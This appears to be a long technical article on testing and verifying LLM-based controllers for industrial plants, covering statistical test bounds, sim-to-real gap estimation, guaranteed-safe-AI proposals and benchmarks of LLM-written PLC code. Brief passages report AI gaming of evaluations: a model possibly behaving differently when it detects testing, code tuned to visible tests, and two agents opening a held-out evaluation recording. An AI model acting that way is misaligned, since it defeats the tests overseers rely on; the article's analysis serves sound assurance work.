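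A search can also miss a violation by chance. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the researchers chose rules for which simulated annealing, a standard search method, found a violation in 55% to 90% of runs. A single search would therefore have missed a real violation 10% to 45% of the time.

If an optimiser searches for failures and finds none, this proves only that the simulated runs passed. It doesn't support a claim about the failure rate, because the 299-run bound requires runs drawn as they occur in operation, and the optimiser didn't draw them that way. The result is stronger evidence if the team first plants known faults in the controller and shows that the same search, with the same budget, finds them.

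### Likely failures and their probability

A search for the smallest margin can find failures that are too unlikely to be useful to engineers. If the optimiser can use any gauge error, it will soon choose one of two metres and overflow the tank. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances and receives a reward for causing a failure, with a larger reward if the disturbances were probable. For the tank, it might find a failure in which the gauge reads 0.2 m too low while the outlet is blocked.

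*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this to ships. The algorithm steers several vessels to try to make them collide with a ship that has a collision-avoidance system. Its reward discourages abrupt turns so that the vessels behave realistically. It receives only the simulated components' outputs, not their internal state, and compensates by keeping a memory of earlier observations. Because it doesn't need the internal state, this approach would suit a plant whose controller is an LLM on someone else's server. The study also found that the trained algorithm could be adapted to a different version of the collision-avoidance system, which could save effort whenever a controller changes.

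To estimate how probable failures are, testers can use *importance sampling*. They simulate rare conditions more often than they occur and give each result a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose the tank's outlet blocks in one shift out of 10,000. The testers block it in half of 1,000 simulated shifts, and the tank overflows in 30 of those. Each overflow gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimated probability is

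$$\frac{30 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 6 \times 10^{-6}$$

per shift. With ordinary random testing, the testers would need about 170,000 shifts to see one overflow on average.

The weights are accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If the outlet actually blocks once in 1,000 shifts, the risk is ten times the estimate. The method also does not cover conditions that the testers never simulate. For a generative controller, these include odd replies that cause a failure when the plant has no fault.

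*Subset simulation* splits a rare failure into more likely steps. If one shift in ten reaches 3.2 m, one in ten of those reaches 3.4 m, and the same fraction passes each of four more steps up to 4.0 m, then the probability of an overflow is one in a million. Each step may need only a few hundred runs, because the testers start new runs from the ones that got furthest. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the car industry tests automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar methods. The practitioners named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

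### Tests that differ from operation

The failure-free bound assumes testers draw situations as they occur in operation. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another, and the problem remains difficult. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is reliable enough is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it only to about 89.9%, even though adverse situations are rarer in the new context.

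A difficulty specific to generative controllers is that the model may be able to detect when it is being tested. If it can, it may behave differently in tests than in use.

### Runs that are not independent

The bound also assumes that runs are independent. The 60 runs on the mixing unit came from only about six situations, each repeated ten times. If repeats of the same situation always ended the same way, the 60 runs would amount to six, and failure rates of up to 39% would remain possible. The effective number of independent runs lies between six and 60, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same fault. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks of LLM agents, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks to calculate margins of error, so that test cases derived from the same task stay together and don't count as separate evidence.

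Decisions within one shift are not independent either, because each decision affects the level that the next one has to deal with. So 3,000 passed shifts of 480 decisions each do not count as 1.4 million independent passes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make the same point about a vehicle's safety monitor and call independence between successive decisions approximate at best.

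Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from a long series of passes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used a model with one extra number, the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case, all tests in a series have the same outcome. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing the whole series, however long it is.

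They next considered an assessor who is 90% sure that the tests are independent and gives positive and negative correlation a 5% chance each. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, confidence in the system rises as passes accumulate, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because an endless series of passes is also what one would see if the tests were too easy or the checking software could not detect failures. Assessors should look for such explanations before running many more tests.

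### A model that does not stay the same

Many LLMs give slightly different results to the same input even with random sampling switched off. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and how many it processes at once can change the order in which it adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which then affects the rest of the reply.

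The failure-free bound allows for random behaviour, as long as the randomness is the same in testing and in operation. But random behaviour makes failures harder to investigate, because engineers may be unable to reproduce them. It also makes rerunning a failed case, a common way of checking repairs, less reliable. If a controller fails on a certain prompt 20% of the time, it will pass a single rerun 80% of the time even without a repair.

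Updates are a bigger problem. If a company rents an LLM over the internet, the supplier may replace the model or change the software around it. Either change voids the passed tests, just as it would void a proof. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that records the software version with every decision, so that each piece of evidence can at least be matched to its version. The plant's owner can also insist on a fixed version or run the model on its own computers.

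Otherwise, someone has to repeat the tests after each update. Supporting a failure rate of 0.1% per shift takes 2,995 shifts of 480 decisions each. At two seconds per reply, one copy of the model needs 33 days, so a supplier that updates monthly would release the next version before the tests finished. With 33 copies the work takes a day, which is practical. For the limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour, even a thousand copies would need six weeks for every update.

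An LLM keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software usually puts earlier readings, commands and rejection messages into each new prompt. By the end of a shift, the prompt may contain hundreds of them. A ten-minute test that starts with an empty history never produces such a prompt, however often testers repeat it. The assumption that tests are independent is most reasonable when the system returns to the same condition before each test, which a growing history prevents.

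Testers should therefore run whole shifts, letting the history build up as it would in the plant, and count each shift as one test. If the controller keeps its history for a month, each test must cover a month, and 299 tests require about 25 years of simulated operation. Engineers can shorten the tests by clearing the history at the start of each shift or by including only the last ten decisions in the prompt, but the model then has no record of a leak that began an hour earlier.

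## What follows when the twin differs from the plant?

A thousand simulated shifts without an overflow are evidence about the plant only if it responds to commands in much the same way as the twin. No twin matches its plant exactly, and the *twin-plant gap* is the difference between what the twin predicts and what the plant does under the same commands. Engineers can allow for the gap if they know how large it can get, but this is hard to find out, especially near dangerous limits.

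### Where the gap comes from

The table gives a tank example for each main cause. In every row, the controller orders full inflow for one minute while the outlet is blocked, and the twin predicts a 60 cm rise.

| Cause | Example | Level above prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | Pipework inside the tank reduces its effective cross-section from 2.0 to 1.8 m² | 6.7 cm |
| Missing physics | The twin leaves out a second inlet, which leaks 0.001 m³/s | 3 cm |
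| Sensor fault | The gauge reads 5 cm too low | 5 cm |
| State estimation | The twin averages the last 10 seconds of readings while the level is rising by 1 cm/s | 5 cm |
| Actuator fault | The valve closes 5 seconds late | 5 cm |
| Wear | An eroded valve lets through 5% more than it did when new | 3 cm |
| Command outside the fitted range | Engineers fitted the twin at low flows, and the fully open valve delivers 10% more than it predicts | 6 cm |

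Each error is small, but all seven together would put the level nearly 0.4 m above the prediction. Some also vary from run to run. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lists sensor noise, actuator delays and uncertain parameters as reasons why two runs with the same starting state and the same commands can end in different states.

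Ordinary operation may not reveal the difference between the twin and the plant. Suppose the operators usually fill the tank at a tenth of the maximum inflow. The wrong cross-section then makes the twin's predicted level drift from the real one by only 0.7 cm per minute, which is easy to miss if the gauge is noisy. Updating the twin with new readings doesn't necessarily help, because this corrects its level but not its cross-section. The error matters more with a generative controller, which may choose commands that no operator has used and that the twin hasn't been fitted to.

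### When a margin carries over to the plant

Suppose that, under the same commands, the level in the plant never differs by more than $e$ from the level in the twin at the same moment. If the twin's level peaks at 3.7 m, the plant's level peaks at 3.7 m plus $e$ at most. In terms of the robustness margin $\rho$, the distance by which a run satisfies a rule,

$$\rho_{\text{plant}} \;\ge\; \rho_{\text{twin}} - e$$

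A run whose margin in the twin is greater than $e$ therefore satisfies the rule in the plant too. The same argument works for more complicated rules in signal temporal logic, because operators such as "and", "or" and "always" only take the smallest or largest of several distances. If none of those distances changes by more than $e$, the smallest and largest don't either.

In the tank, a controller proposes full inflow for one minute from a level of 3.38 m. The twin predicts 3.98 m, which is under the 4.0 m limit, and the proposal passes. If the effective cross-section is 1.8 square metres, the level actually rises by

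$$\frac{60 \times 0.02}{1.8} = 0.667 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 4.05 m. The margin in the twin was 0.02 m and the gap was 0.067 m, so the pass implied nothing about the plant. With an allowance for the gap, full inflow is safe only from 3.33 m or below, whereas the twin alone would permit it from just under 3.40 m. A margin smaller than the gap is inconclusive. It doesn't show that the plant will break the rule, because the plant may happen to behave just as the twin predicts.

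The argument assumes that the twin and the plant receive the same commands. This is true when the twin checks a single command and the PLC then carries it out. Over a whole shift, however, the controller responds to the plant's gauge, which shows a slightly different level from the one in the twin, and it may issue a different command as a result. An LLM's reply can change a lot when a reading changes slightly, so a small gap could make the plant's shift completely different from the twin's.

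The gap between the twin and the plant also grows over time. Five minutes of full inflow into an empty tank gives a level of 3.00 m in the twin and 3.33 m in a plant tank with the smaller cross-section. If the twin restarts from the measured level before every decision, engineers need to allow only for the gap that builds up between one decision and the next, plus any measurement error.

A single value of $e$ can be more cautious than necessary. The gap due to the wrong cross-section is proportional to the inflow, so it disappears when the valve is closed. But a fixed allowance of 6.7 cm would reject even a command for zero inflow once the level is above 3.93 m.

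### Measuring the gap on real machines

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, used the margin argument on a four-legged robot. The rule was that the robot must not overshoot a commanded speed by too much in the first half second, and must then stay close to that speed for another second. They ran two searches. One looked for the commanded speed that gave the smallest margin in the simulator, and the other for the speed at which the simulator's margin and the robot's differed most. Subtracting the second result from the first gave a lower bound on the robot's own margin, in metres per second:

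$$0.014 - 0.105 = -0.091$$

The controller passed in simulation, but its margin was far smaller than the gap between the simulation and the real robot. In the worst laboratory run, the robot broke the rule, with a margin of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the likely reason was that the battery's voltage dropped as it discharged, until the motors could no longer reach the highest speed. They took the negative bound as a prediction of failure, although it only meant that they couldn't rule failure out.

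The bound applies to the average margin at each commanded speed, and the search works only if margins change smoothly with speed. The bound also depends on the surroundings. When the robot walked backwards down a ramp of about four degrees, the gap rose to 0.127, so an allowance based on the laboratory gap would have been too small outdoors. Similarly, engineers who measure a plant's gap in summer may have to measure it again in winter.

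Later that year, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames replaced the search with random sampling in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They sent a small wheeled robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its state one time step later with the prediction of a simple set of equations. After $N$ repetitions, they took the largest difference as the gap. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new difference drawn in the same way exceeds this value with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This is the earlier bound for failure-free tests, applied to model errors instead of controller failures.

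The largest difference in 600 samples was 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of steps differ by no more than this, and a larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with this bound. Akella and colleagues then added random errors of up to this size to the equations and adjusted the controller until it passed in simulation. It succeeded in all 40 test runs on hardware, and a similar controller for the four-legged robot succeeded in all ten. These are good results for controllers that nobody had tuned on the machines, although 40 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

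The 99.5% applies to a single time step, and the test runs lasted up to 200 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, the chance of staying within the measured gap for all 200 steps could be as low as 37%. Adding random errors in simulation also doesn't test for errors that always go in the same direction. Suppose the tank's gap is 6.7 cm per decision. Over five decisions, random errors of up to that size typically add up to about 9 cm, but a consistent error from a wrong cross-section adds up to 33 cm.

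The bound also holds only for states and commands drawn from the same distribution as the samples. The 0.5% of steps with larger errors might all occur at full inflow near the top of the tank. If a controller often puts the tank in that state, errors would exceed the estimated gap much more often than once in 200 steps. A new version of an LLM may choose different commands from the old one, so the company may have to estimate the gap again after an update even though the plant hasn't changed.

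### When a better simulator stands in for the plant

A *simulation-gap function* avoids the waste of a single number by giving a separate limit for each state and command. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compute one from a grid of samples. They measure the difference between the model and the system at each grid point and fit a function $q$ that is at least as large as every measured difference. To cover the states in between, they add an allowance:

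$$\big|\hat{f}(x,u) - f(x,u)\big| \;\le\; q(x,u) + L\,\varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the next state according to the model, $\hat{f}$ is the system's actual next state, $x$ is the current state and $u$ is the command. Every state is within $\varepsilon$ of a grid point, and $L$ limits how fast the difference and the fitted function can change from one state to another.

For the tank, engineers could measure the gap at full inflow from levels 10 cm apart, so that no level is more than 5 cm from a sample. If the largest measured gap is 6.7 cm, and the gap changes by at most 0.1 cm for each centimetre of level, then the gap is at most 7.2 cm at any level. Closer samples give a tighter limit. On a simulated pendulum, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the limit on one of the two gaps from 0.20 to 0.06.

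Sangeerth and colleagues describe this guarantee as 100% correct, but they estimate $L$ from data. If the gap rises steeply between two grid points, perhaps because the tank narrows there, both the estimate of $L$ and the guarantee can be wrong. Someone must also choose the shape of the fitted function beforehand, and a poor choice makes the allowance unnecessarily large. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network as the fitted function. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half for a wheeled robot described by only two position variables.

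Randomness is a problem for these functions. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller based on the 2024 method 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. A controller based on their new version, which allows for random variation, had no collisions in 1,000 runs. However, the stated guarantee, with about 96% confidence, covers only the robot's average path, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. For example, if half of the tank's runs peak at 3.2 m and half at 4.2 m, the average peak is 3.7 m, which is within the safe limit even though half the runs exceed it.

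The published gap function allows the robot's position to be wrong by about 0.11 m per time step, but the robot moves only 0.01 m per step at top speed. If errors were that large and always pushed the robot in the worst direction, no controller could keep it away from obstacles. The 1,000 successful runs are therefore better evidence for the controller than the guarantee is.

In all three papers, the "real" system is a more detailed simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. This makes it possible to collect the data, but it leaves out the gap between the simulator and the plant. If the equations are within $e_1$ of the simulator, and the simulator is within $e_2$ of the plant, then the equations are within $e_1 + e_2$ of the plant. The papers measure only $e_1$, and the 2025 and 2026 papers leave work with real systems for the future.

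Measuring $e_2$ the same way for the tank, once at each of the 8,421 points on a grid of 401 levels and 21 inflows, would take about six days at one minute per point. Repeating each measurement 1,000 times, as the 2026 study did in simulation to average out the randomness, would take 16 years.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Sometimes engineers want to know how often the controller will succeed in the plant, and don't need a limit on the gap at every moment. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate this with a method called SureSim. It uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. The testers run the controller in a large number of simulated situations. They also try a few situations both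 in simulation and on the real machine, and use these pairs to correct the simulated average. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the average result of the $N$ simulations without a real counterpart. In the second term, $y_j$ is the real result of pair $j$ and $f_j$ is the simulated result.

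Suppose a controller succeeds in 97% of a large set of simulated shifts. In 40 paired shifts, each run in both the twin and the plant, it succeeds in 95% of the twin runs and 90% of the plant runs. The twin's success rate is five percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the plant is 97 − 5 = 92%.

How much this helps depends on whether the twin and the plant fail in the same shifts. The 40 pairs contain two simulated failures and four real ones. The table gives the approximate standard error of the estimate, assuming that the number of simulations is very large:

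| Evidence | Pairs that disagree | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real shifts, no simulations | – | 4.7 points |
| Both simulated failures also fail in the plant | 2 | 3.4 points |
| Both simulated failures succeed in the plant | 6 | 6.1 points |

In the last row, the estimate is still 92%, but the testers would have learned more by ignoring the twin. They can't fix this with more simulations, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs.

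Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up objects, most of them toy kitchen items. One controller was a diffusion model trained only to put a tomato on a plate. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for this controller's average score narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. They report that matching this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. For π0, a general-purpose generative model, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 20%.

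In a third test, π0 started from only three positions, all fairly easy. Its real scores varied little, and the simulated scores did not predict the variation that remained (the correlation was about −0.05). No version of the method did better than real trials alone.

The saving is modest, but the method accounts for a poor simulator, since the confidence interval stays wide if the paired results disagree. The method assumes that the extra simulations and the paired trials come from the same range of situations. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the objects in the extra simulations came from a separate collection of 3D models.

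A controller that samples its commands makes it harder to get matching pairs, because it may succeed in one run and fail in the other even with a perfect simulator. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed in both runs and averaging over 20 slightly different simulated starting positions. Engineers who rent an LLM over the internet may be unable to fix the seed, so they would have to rely more on averaging.

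### Averages and dangerous limits

A success rate of 92% is an average over situations, so the controller might succeed in 92% of shifts of every kind, or succeed in every ordinary shift and fail whenever the outlet is blocked. An average margin can hide failures too. If nine shifts have a margin of 0.4 m and the tenth overflows with a margin of −0.6 m, the average is still 0.3 m. Engineers can estimate a separate average for blocked outlets, but only from real trials with blocked outlets.

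Those trials are hard to get on an industrial plant. When the robot arm drops a toy, someone can pick it up and start the next trial, but it would be too dangerous to measure how often a controller overfills a petrol tank by running it on a real one. The real data for a plant therefore come mostly from normal operation, far from the limits, where a controller failure would do little harm and the gap between the twin and the plant may also be smaller.

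Engineers can measure some gaps without bringing the plant near a dangerous state. They can find the tank's effective cross-section by running full inflow for a minute from a level of 1 m, if the tank has the same shape further up. They can also fill it with water instead of petrol. A reactor is more difficult because heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat, so a model that fits well at normal temperatures may be badly wrong near a runaway. Experiments in a small pilot plant help, but a small vessel loses heat more easily than a large one.

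### Power plants that did not behave like their models

Large solar, wind and battery plants feed the electricity grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they react to a disturbance. Grid planners can't cause a major fault to test a plant, so simulation models are often the only practical way to observe its response to a large disturbance (Kamel, 2026, *Tuning IBR Plant EMT Models for Interconnection Requirements*).

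The models have often been wrong. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. Its *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024) reports that poor modelling and poor study practices contributed. Its 2025 follow-up, *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*, adds that the models planners received for their studies before connecting plants to the grid did not accurately represent how those plants behaved.

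*Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* describes four of the disturbances, all in California, in which solar plants reacted in ways that the simulations had not shown. After one disturbance, which followed a wildfire, NERC found that most large solar plants briefly stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below roughly 86 to 90% of normal. About half of them took more than a second to recover. Most grid planners also said that errors or omissions made the models they had received from plant owners unusable.

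Much of the missing behaviour was in software. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* explains that a configuration setting can make an inverter-based plant disconnect even when its equipment is under no physical strain. A model with the right electrical equations can still miss this if nobody copies the setting into it. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from the Midwest's grid reliability organisation (MRO), attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour.

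More detailed models can help. Thant's *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* reports that a team reproduced one real oscillation by simulating the plants and the local grid in much finer detail. One critical element was the delay in the plants' own meters. In February 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved new reliability standards for such models (*Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards*, 2026).

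These failures did not require a generative controller. Many came from ordinary settings that the plants' owners could have looked up, and they became apparent only during a real disturbance. A company that relies on a twin to approve an LLM's actions during rare faults faces a similar problem, because it has the least data about those faults.

### Can a proof about a model assure the physical world?

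The same problem is central to a wider dispute about AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that powerful AI systems should come with a mathematical model of their effects on the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Opponents doubt that anyone can build a good enough model.

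Even the short proof for the tank is no more certain than the measurements of the tank's cross-section and of the gap, and a tank is an easy case. A model of how an AI system affects a hospital or a city would need far more facts, many of them about people, and nobody could test it under conditions close to the outcomes that matter most.

Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be perfect, because a proof can allow for errors with known limits, as the margin argument does. A proof also leaves people less to examine, since they can check a model, a specification and a list of assumptions instead of billions of parameters. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) states formally that a guarantee about a model applies to a physical system only when an explicit assumption connecting the two is true.

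The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. Its director, Ammann, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 and accepts part of the objection there. As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then check with special care. The planned models would also represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. During operation, software would check whether new observations still fit the model. In the tank, such a check could reveal the wrong cross-section within a minute, because the level would rise by 67 cm instead of 60, but it would be less useful if the first observable difference were itself an accident, such as an explosion.

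Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme, as evidence that the approach can work. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This strongly supports proofs about software, because a program is already a formal object and a model of it can be almost exact, apart from the translation and hardware problems that also affect PLC code. It gives less support to proofs about a reactor, whose model depends on measured quantities and may leave out a side reaction.

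The disagreement is partly about what counts as a guarantee. A proof that allows for the gap between twin and plant is much better than a few passed simulations, because it covers every case within its stated limits. But measuring that gap from a sample makes any claim about the plant statistical, however strict the proof is. If the sample contains only normal operation, the claim doesn't extend to emergencies.

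ARIA's programme may not settle the question soon. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical applications such as energy networks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the programme needed results sooner and could get feedback faster in information technology. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications, as its *Safeguarded AI* records, and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

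The published reasons for the change of direction do not include models of physical systems proving too inaccurate, so the change is not evidence against the idea. The first round of physical projects is continuing to its scheduled end, and Ammann still lists industrial process control and water treatment among possible later applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

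## Why can a controller pass its tests and still break the specification?

Even if a twin matched its plant perfectly, engineers could still simulate the wrong cases or check the wrong rules. PLC code written by LLMs is useful for studying this problem because researchers have both tested such programs and checked them formally.

### From LLM4PLC to SemaPLC

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) sent compiler and model checker errors back to the LLM to repair. This raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. However, the model checker examined a design that the LLM had written beforehand, not the final PLC program, so the proof did not cover any mistakes the LLM made in turning the design into code.

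*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) moves the formal check to the program itself. Separate LLM agents plan, write and debug the code, and an agent writes the formal rules if the user supplies none. With GPT-4o, all 23 test programs compiled but only ten passed the formal check. *AutoPLC* (2024) focuses on repairing compiler errors. On the Agents4PLC tasks, all its programs compiled and 78.3% passed validation.

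SemaPLC, the system from August 2026 that KUKA uses, adds tests on a running copy of the program. Tu and colleagues compared it with the three older systems, using seven LLMs and two sets of tasks. In 117 tasks the LLM writes a single program block, which a model checker then grades. In the other 65 it writes the logic for a section of a plant, which has to work inside an existing project. The average results on the project tasks were:

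| System | Programs that compiled | Text-based checks (0–100) | Agreement with reference when run (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 |

The text-based checks search the source code, without running it, for expected features such as a required function call or constant. For the last column, the researchers ran each program and a hidden reference program under up to six scenarios and compared sampled outputs.

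A program that fails to build or lacks an expected output scores zero in that column, so 52.2 understates how often working programs were right. Tu and colleagues break down the results for one LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With SemaPLC, 54.1% of its checks were correct, 3.3% failed because the program did not build or run, 18.2% because an output was missing, and 24.4% because a value was wrong. So about 31% of the outputs that could be compared were wrong. Most of the wrong values came from scenarios where an input went outside its limits, which is when interlocks matter most.

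The text-based checks are a poor guide to behaviour. Of the three older systems, LLM4PLC has the best text score and the worst score when its code is run. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC has the lowest text score of all four systems and the highest score when run. Compilation can also mislead, especially for long programs. In Chen and colleagues' scan-by-scan tests, more LLM-written programs compiled than behaved correctly. The gap was 4 percentage points when the reference had at most 20 lines and 24 points when it had more than 80. Newer models would probably do better on all these measures.

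### When two alarms compete

One of the project tasks comes from a coking refinery, which turns heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. A setpoint must change to 500 if a flow is too low and to 2,500 if a transmitter sending measurements to the controller has a fault. If both happen at once, the fault takes priority.

The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did not compile. The one from Agents4PLC did, and in simplified form it works like this:

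```
IF Fault   THEN Setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF LowFlow THEN Setpoint := 500;  END_IF;
```

If both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the value from the first. SemaPLC's draft also compiled, but it used 2,500 for both alarms.

| Low flow | Transmitter fault | Required setpoint | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 500 | 500 | **2,500** |
| No | Yes | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
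| Yes | Yes | 2,500 | **500** | 2,500 |

Each program is wrong in only one case. SemaPLC's own test forced a low flow and revealed a wrong setpoint. The LLM then repaired the program, which passed when SemaPLC repeated the tests for low flow and for the fault. The Agents4PLC program would pass a test of each alarm on its own. Tu and colleagues found its error by reading the code, not by running it. If the faulty transmitter measures the flow, it may report a false low flow, so a fault and a low-flow reading could occur together quite often.

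### Gaps in the formal checks

Agents4PLC set the threshold for a "verified pass" at 80% of the rules. Single-block tasks have about five rules each, so a typical program can break one and still pass.

The model checker also left many rules undecided. In a separate count of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC, it reached a verdict on about 77% of 6,672 rules. It decided none of the 174 rules for the 32 programs with timers, mostly because it did not support the rule's pattern or could not translate the program. Tu and colleagues count undecided rules as unsatisfied, so the pass rate depends partly on which rules the checker can decide.

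Some of the rules were also wrong. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks before the experiment and found defects in the reference checks for 43 of them, including wrong constants, contradictions, rules that were always true and thresholds that the requirements did not support. The engineers eventually revised 53 tasks.

These results show four different gaps between passing the checks and being safe:

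| Gap | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| Tests cover only a sample of cases | No test combines a blocked outlet with a gauge that reads too low |
| A proof does not finish | The checker cannot handle the timer that closes the valve |
| A rule misstates the engineer's intent | The rule gives the limit as 4.4 m instead of 4.0 m |
| The rules omit a hazard | No rule stops the pump from running dry |

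### Programs that fit the visible tests

A controller can pass its tests and still break the specification because the tests check only some of the cases the specification covers. This matters even more if the LLM can see the test results and revise its program until every test passes.

Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, show how large the difference can be. They tried to recover lost PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. An LLM received a summary of 4,000 scans and wrote a program to reproduce them. It could check its program against the recording up to three times. The researchers then ran the results on other inputs:

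| Inputs | Programs that matched exactly | Average share of scans that matched |
|---|---|---|
| The recording the LLM worked from | 43 of 47 | 96.5% |
| New random inputs | 25 of 45 | 94.1% |
| Inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour | 12 of 47 | 83.2% |

One program, a pulse generator, fell from a perfect match to a 13% match on the inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour. Most errors were in parts of the program that the recording did not cover, such as what happens when a counter reaches its limit. In one preliminary test, the LLM assumed a delay of 1 second instead of 1.5 because the recording showed only that the delay was longer than some minimum.

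For 31 of the programs that had failed on rare behaviour, Chang and Khan gave a fresh LLM agent a second recording that included such behaviour. Average agreement on further inputs of the same kind rose from 80% to 98%, so the main problem was missing evidence rather than the LLM's ability. Checking against the original recording alone would not have revealed this problem, because 43 programs matched it perfectly.

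Hidden tests help if the LLM cannot access them. Two of Chang and Khan's early agents opened a recording meant for the final evaluation, so the researchers excluded both agents from those results. In Chen and colleagues' system, an LLM writes the tests before any code exists, and the LLM that writes the code never sees them. The system writes several programs, fixes compiler errors and uses the tests to choose one program. It raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%.

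Hidden tests still check only a sample of a controller's behavior, and small choices in their design can affect how many failures they catch. When Chen and colleagues compared outputs only at every fifth scan, they missed between 12% and 28% of the failures, depending on which scan they started from.

### Proofs that do not finish

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-written programs in simulated plants with equipment such as grippers, lifts and conveyors. It adapted the same four systems to use GPT-5.5 and gave each 100 tasks, with 473 test cases in total. SemaPLC's compile-and-run checks passed 89 programs. In the simulated plants, those programs completed the task in 58% of cases and broke a safety rule in 20%.

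Agents4PLC's formal checks gave these results:

| Result of the formal check | Programs | Cases completed | Cases with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules proved | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| A rule still violated after all repairs | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| A rule held only vacuously | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Time ran out | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |

All the observed safety violations came from programs whose checks had timed out, so the checker gave no verdict where one would have been most useful. This does not show that completing the checks would have made those programs safer, because the timed-out and completed groups contain different tasks. Complicated programs are probably both harder to check and more likely to fail.

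Giving the checker more time made little difference for LLM4PLC. The checker had timed out on 63 of LLM4PLC's designs, and when Kim and colleagues allowed five minutes for each, it refuted two and timed out again on the other 61. For 15 of those 61, it had found a violated rule before the time ran out, but the original setup did not pass such findings to the LLM. A system should keep them, since a valid counterexample is useful even if the rest of the check never finishes.

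The failures with timers in the SemaPLC study come from particular tools and are not a general limit. In the ladder-diagram experiments, the same checker, PLCverif, reached verdicts on ten programs with timers.

### Rules that misstate the intent

In Kim and colleagues' table, programs that violated a rule completed 92% of their cases, almost the same share as programs that the checker had proved to follow their rules. An LLM wrote the rules, so some were probably wrong or stricter than the task required.

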